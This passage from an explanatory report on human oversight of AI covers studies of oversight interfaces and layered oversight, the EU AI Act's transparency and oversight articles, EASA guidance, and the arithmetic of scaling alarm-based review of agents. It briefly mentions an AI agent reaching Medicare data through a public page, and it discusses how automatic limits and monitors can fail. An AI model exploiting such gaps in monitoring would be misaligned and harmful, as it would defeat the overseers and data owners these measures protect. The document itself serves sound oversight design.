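Mao and colleagues tested the method with 24 people, 17 of them computer science students. Each analysed two hospital scenarios, one with an ordinary goal-oriented method and the other with the new steps added. Two experts who did not know which method had produced which requirements rated the results from 1 to 5:

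| Quality of the requirements | Ordinary method | With the new steps |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Visible links from gaps to requirements | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Conformance to the expected structure | 4.21 | 4.58 |
| Feasibility | 3.75 | 3.96 |
| Completeness | 3.63 | 3.67 |
| Traceable chain of reasoning | 3.79 | 3.71 |
| Overall | 3.71 | 3.88 |

The experts saw almost no improvement in completeness, the quality that matters most for finding omitted information, although the participants believed that the new steps had made their analysis more complete. Mao and colleagues describe a procedure in which every participant used the ordinary method first, so practice may explain part of the improvement in other qualities. The new steps added only about a minute and a half to a half-hour task. Mao and colleagues present the results as initial evidence and have not tested the method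 in an industrial project.

### Checking work that one used to do

A requirement that the paralegal verify the evidence assumes that she has time and knows which revisions to spend it on. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied how people approach such a job. In four workshops, 12 psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each.

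Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grade with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. They later suggested focusing on answers with zero or full marks, on unusual answers, and on cases where an error would make a student fail.

The participants wanted to have a clear role, understand the AI's abilities and decisions, contribute meaningfully, and have contact with colleagues and the AI. A lack of information made their role less clear. One participant said it was hard to focus on overseeing the system without knowing much about it.

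Participants then drew interfaces on paper. Some sorted the answers so that overseers could start with the AI's least confident grades. Two groups left out the button for accepting each grade because it would encourage users to check every one. Faas and colleagues produced 12 points for designers to consider by combining these ideas with a theory of what makes work satisfying. One suggestion is that the AI's average confidence for each type of exercise may be more useful than a confidence figure for every test.

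The study analysed what participants said and drew. It did not measure how many wrong grades they caught, so it can't show that these interfaces improve oversight. Some participants also wanted the AI to look or talk like a colleague, which Faas and colleagues warn may increase bias.

A grader who sees one answer at a time may not notice that the AI marks a whole type of exercise too harshly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, deal with this by dividing oversight into at least three layers, each with its own information. In a hospital where AI analyses brain scans, the layers might be:

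| Layer | Overseer | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologist | Whether the result for this patient is reliable |
| Systemic | Clinical safety officer | Whether errors are becoming more common |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Whether the hospital meets its legal and contractual duties |

In every layer, the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. For monitoring, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the information is available, whether overseers can detect it, and whether they interpret it correctly. These questions cover the failures in the taxi example. Two more questions are whether the overseer has the authority and skill to act, and whether any action is possible in time.

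Gaube and colleagues turned this into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that each of two overseers might leave a problem to the other. Teams use the template to record which signals overseers receive, how overseers interpret them and how often they check. But a team could fill in "visual alerts" without specifying their accuracy or deadline. Gaube and colleagues say that which signals to provide is still an open question, and they do not report whether teams that use the template catch more errors.

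### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Article 13 covers what the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must tell the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must include:

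- the intended purpose
- the expected accuracy and robustness
- known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks
- the measures for human oversight, including any that help deployers interpret the output
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, detect anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to reject or reverse an output, stop the system, and stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automation.

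Neither article amounts to an information requirement. The instructions can correctly state that a hiring system is 94 percent accurate, but a recruiter needs to know whether it has misjudged the applicant she is considering. Article 14 requires that she be able to understand the system, but does not identify her decisions, the facts she needs for each, or how quickly and accurately she must receive them. A law that covers many industries could hardly specify these details, so the provider has to, for example by requiring that "before the recruiter rejects an applicant, the system shall inform her of any part of the application that it could not read."

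Harmonised standards should eventually help, and one of those planned covers logging, transparency and human oversight. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has officially listed, the law presumes that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline, and the standards were not ready in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The EU has since moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

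The two articles do not apply directly to aircraft or road vehicles, although future EU rules for these must take them into account. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has proposed more specific guidance on explanations. Its *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper* (2024) calls for the applicant for approval to define what explanation a pilot, controller or other user needs to judge the system's output, choose a suitable level of detail, and decide when the explanation should arrive, given how urgent the situation is. Users should be able to request more detail, and the system should warn them of unsafe operating conditions early enough for them to act.

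In November 2025, EASA began consulting on a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA's concept paper leaves each project to set its own figures for timing and detail, but it requires applicants to consider both, which Article 14 does not. Under the paper, applicants should also ensure that explanations are valid, which would be difficult when a language model explains itself.

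### Whether human review can scale

One objection is that people can't review what AI systems do, so engineers should focus on automatic limits. Looking at a billion runs for one second each would take nearly 32 years. People are also bad at watching a system that rarely fails. Gaube and colleagues warn that an overseer without real control creates only an illusion of safety and may become the scapegoat. They accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which might also need guardrails before deployment. Automatic limits, such as a block on unapproved websites or a cap on spending, work at any hour and don't depend on anyone's attention.

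This argument is convincing for fast or irreversible actions, for the same reason that a safety case shouldn't rely on a driver who has too little time to brake. But it is a poor reason to leave people uninformed, because whoever sets the limits needs to know what agents attempt in order to set them well. A list of approved websites might not have prevented the Medicare breach, because the agent got in through a public page that was relevant to its task. Limits can also fail, or a company may remove them for a test, so the overseer needs to know which limits are active, what they have blocked and when one stops working.

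People can oversee AI systems usefully without reading everything. If a company runs a million agent tasks a day and software raises an alarm for one in 1,000, people have 1,000 alarms to check. At five minutes each, this takes 83 hours, or a day's work for about 11 people. If the software raises an alarm for one task in 100, the company needs more than 100 people. Human review can therefore scale only if false alarms are rare, so the specification should set both a limit on false alarms and the share of real breaches the software must catch.

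Reviewers can find out what the alarm misses by checking a random sample of the tasks that did not set it off. As in an acceptance trial, if 2,995 sampled tasks contain no breach, reviewers can be 95 percent confident that the breach rate among such tasks is below one in 1,000. At a million of these tasks a day, that could still mean almost 1,000 undetected breaches daily, so sampling cannot replace automatic limits on the most dangerous actions.
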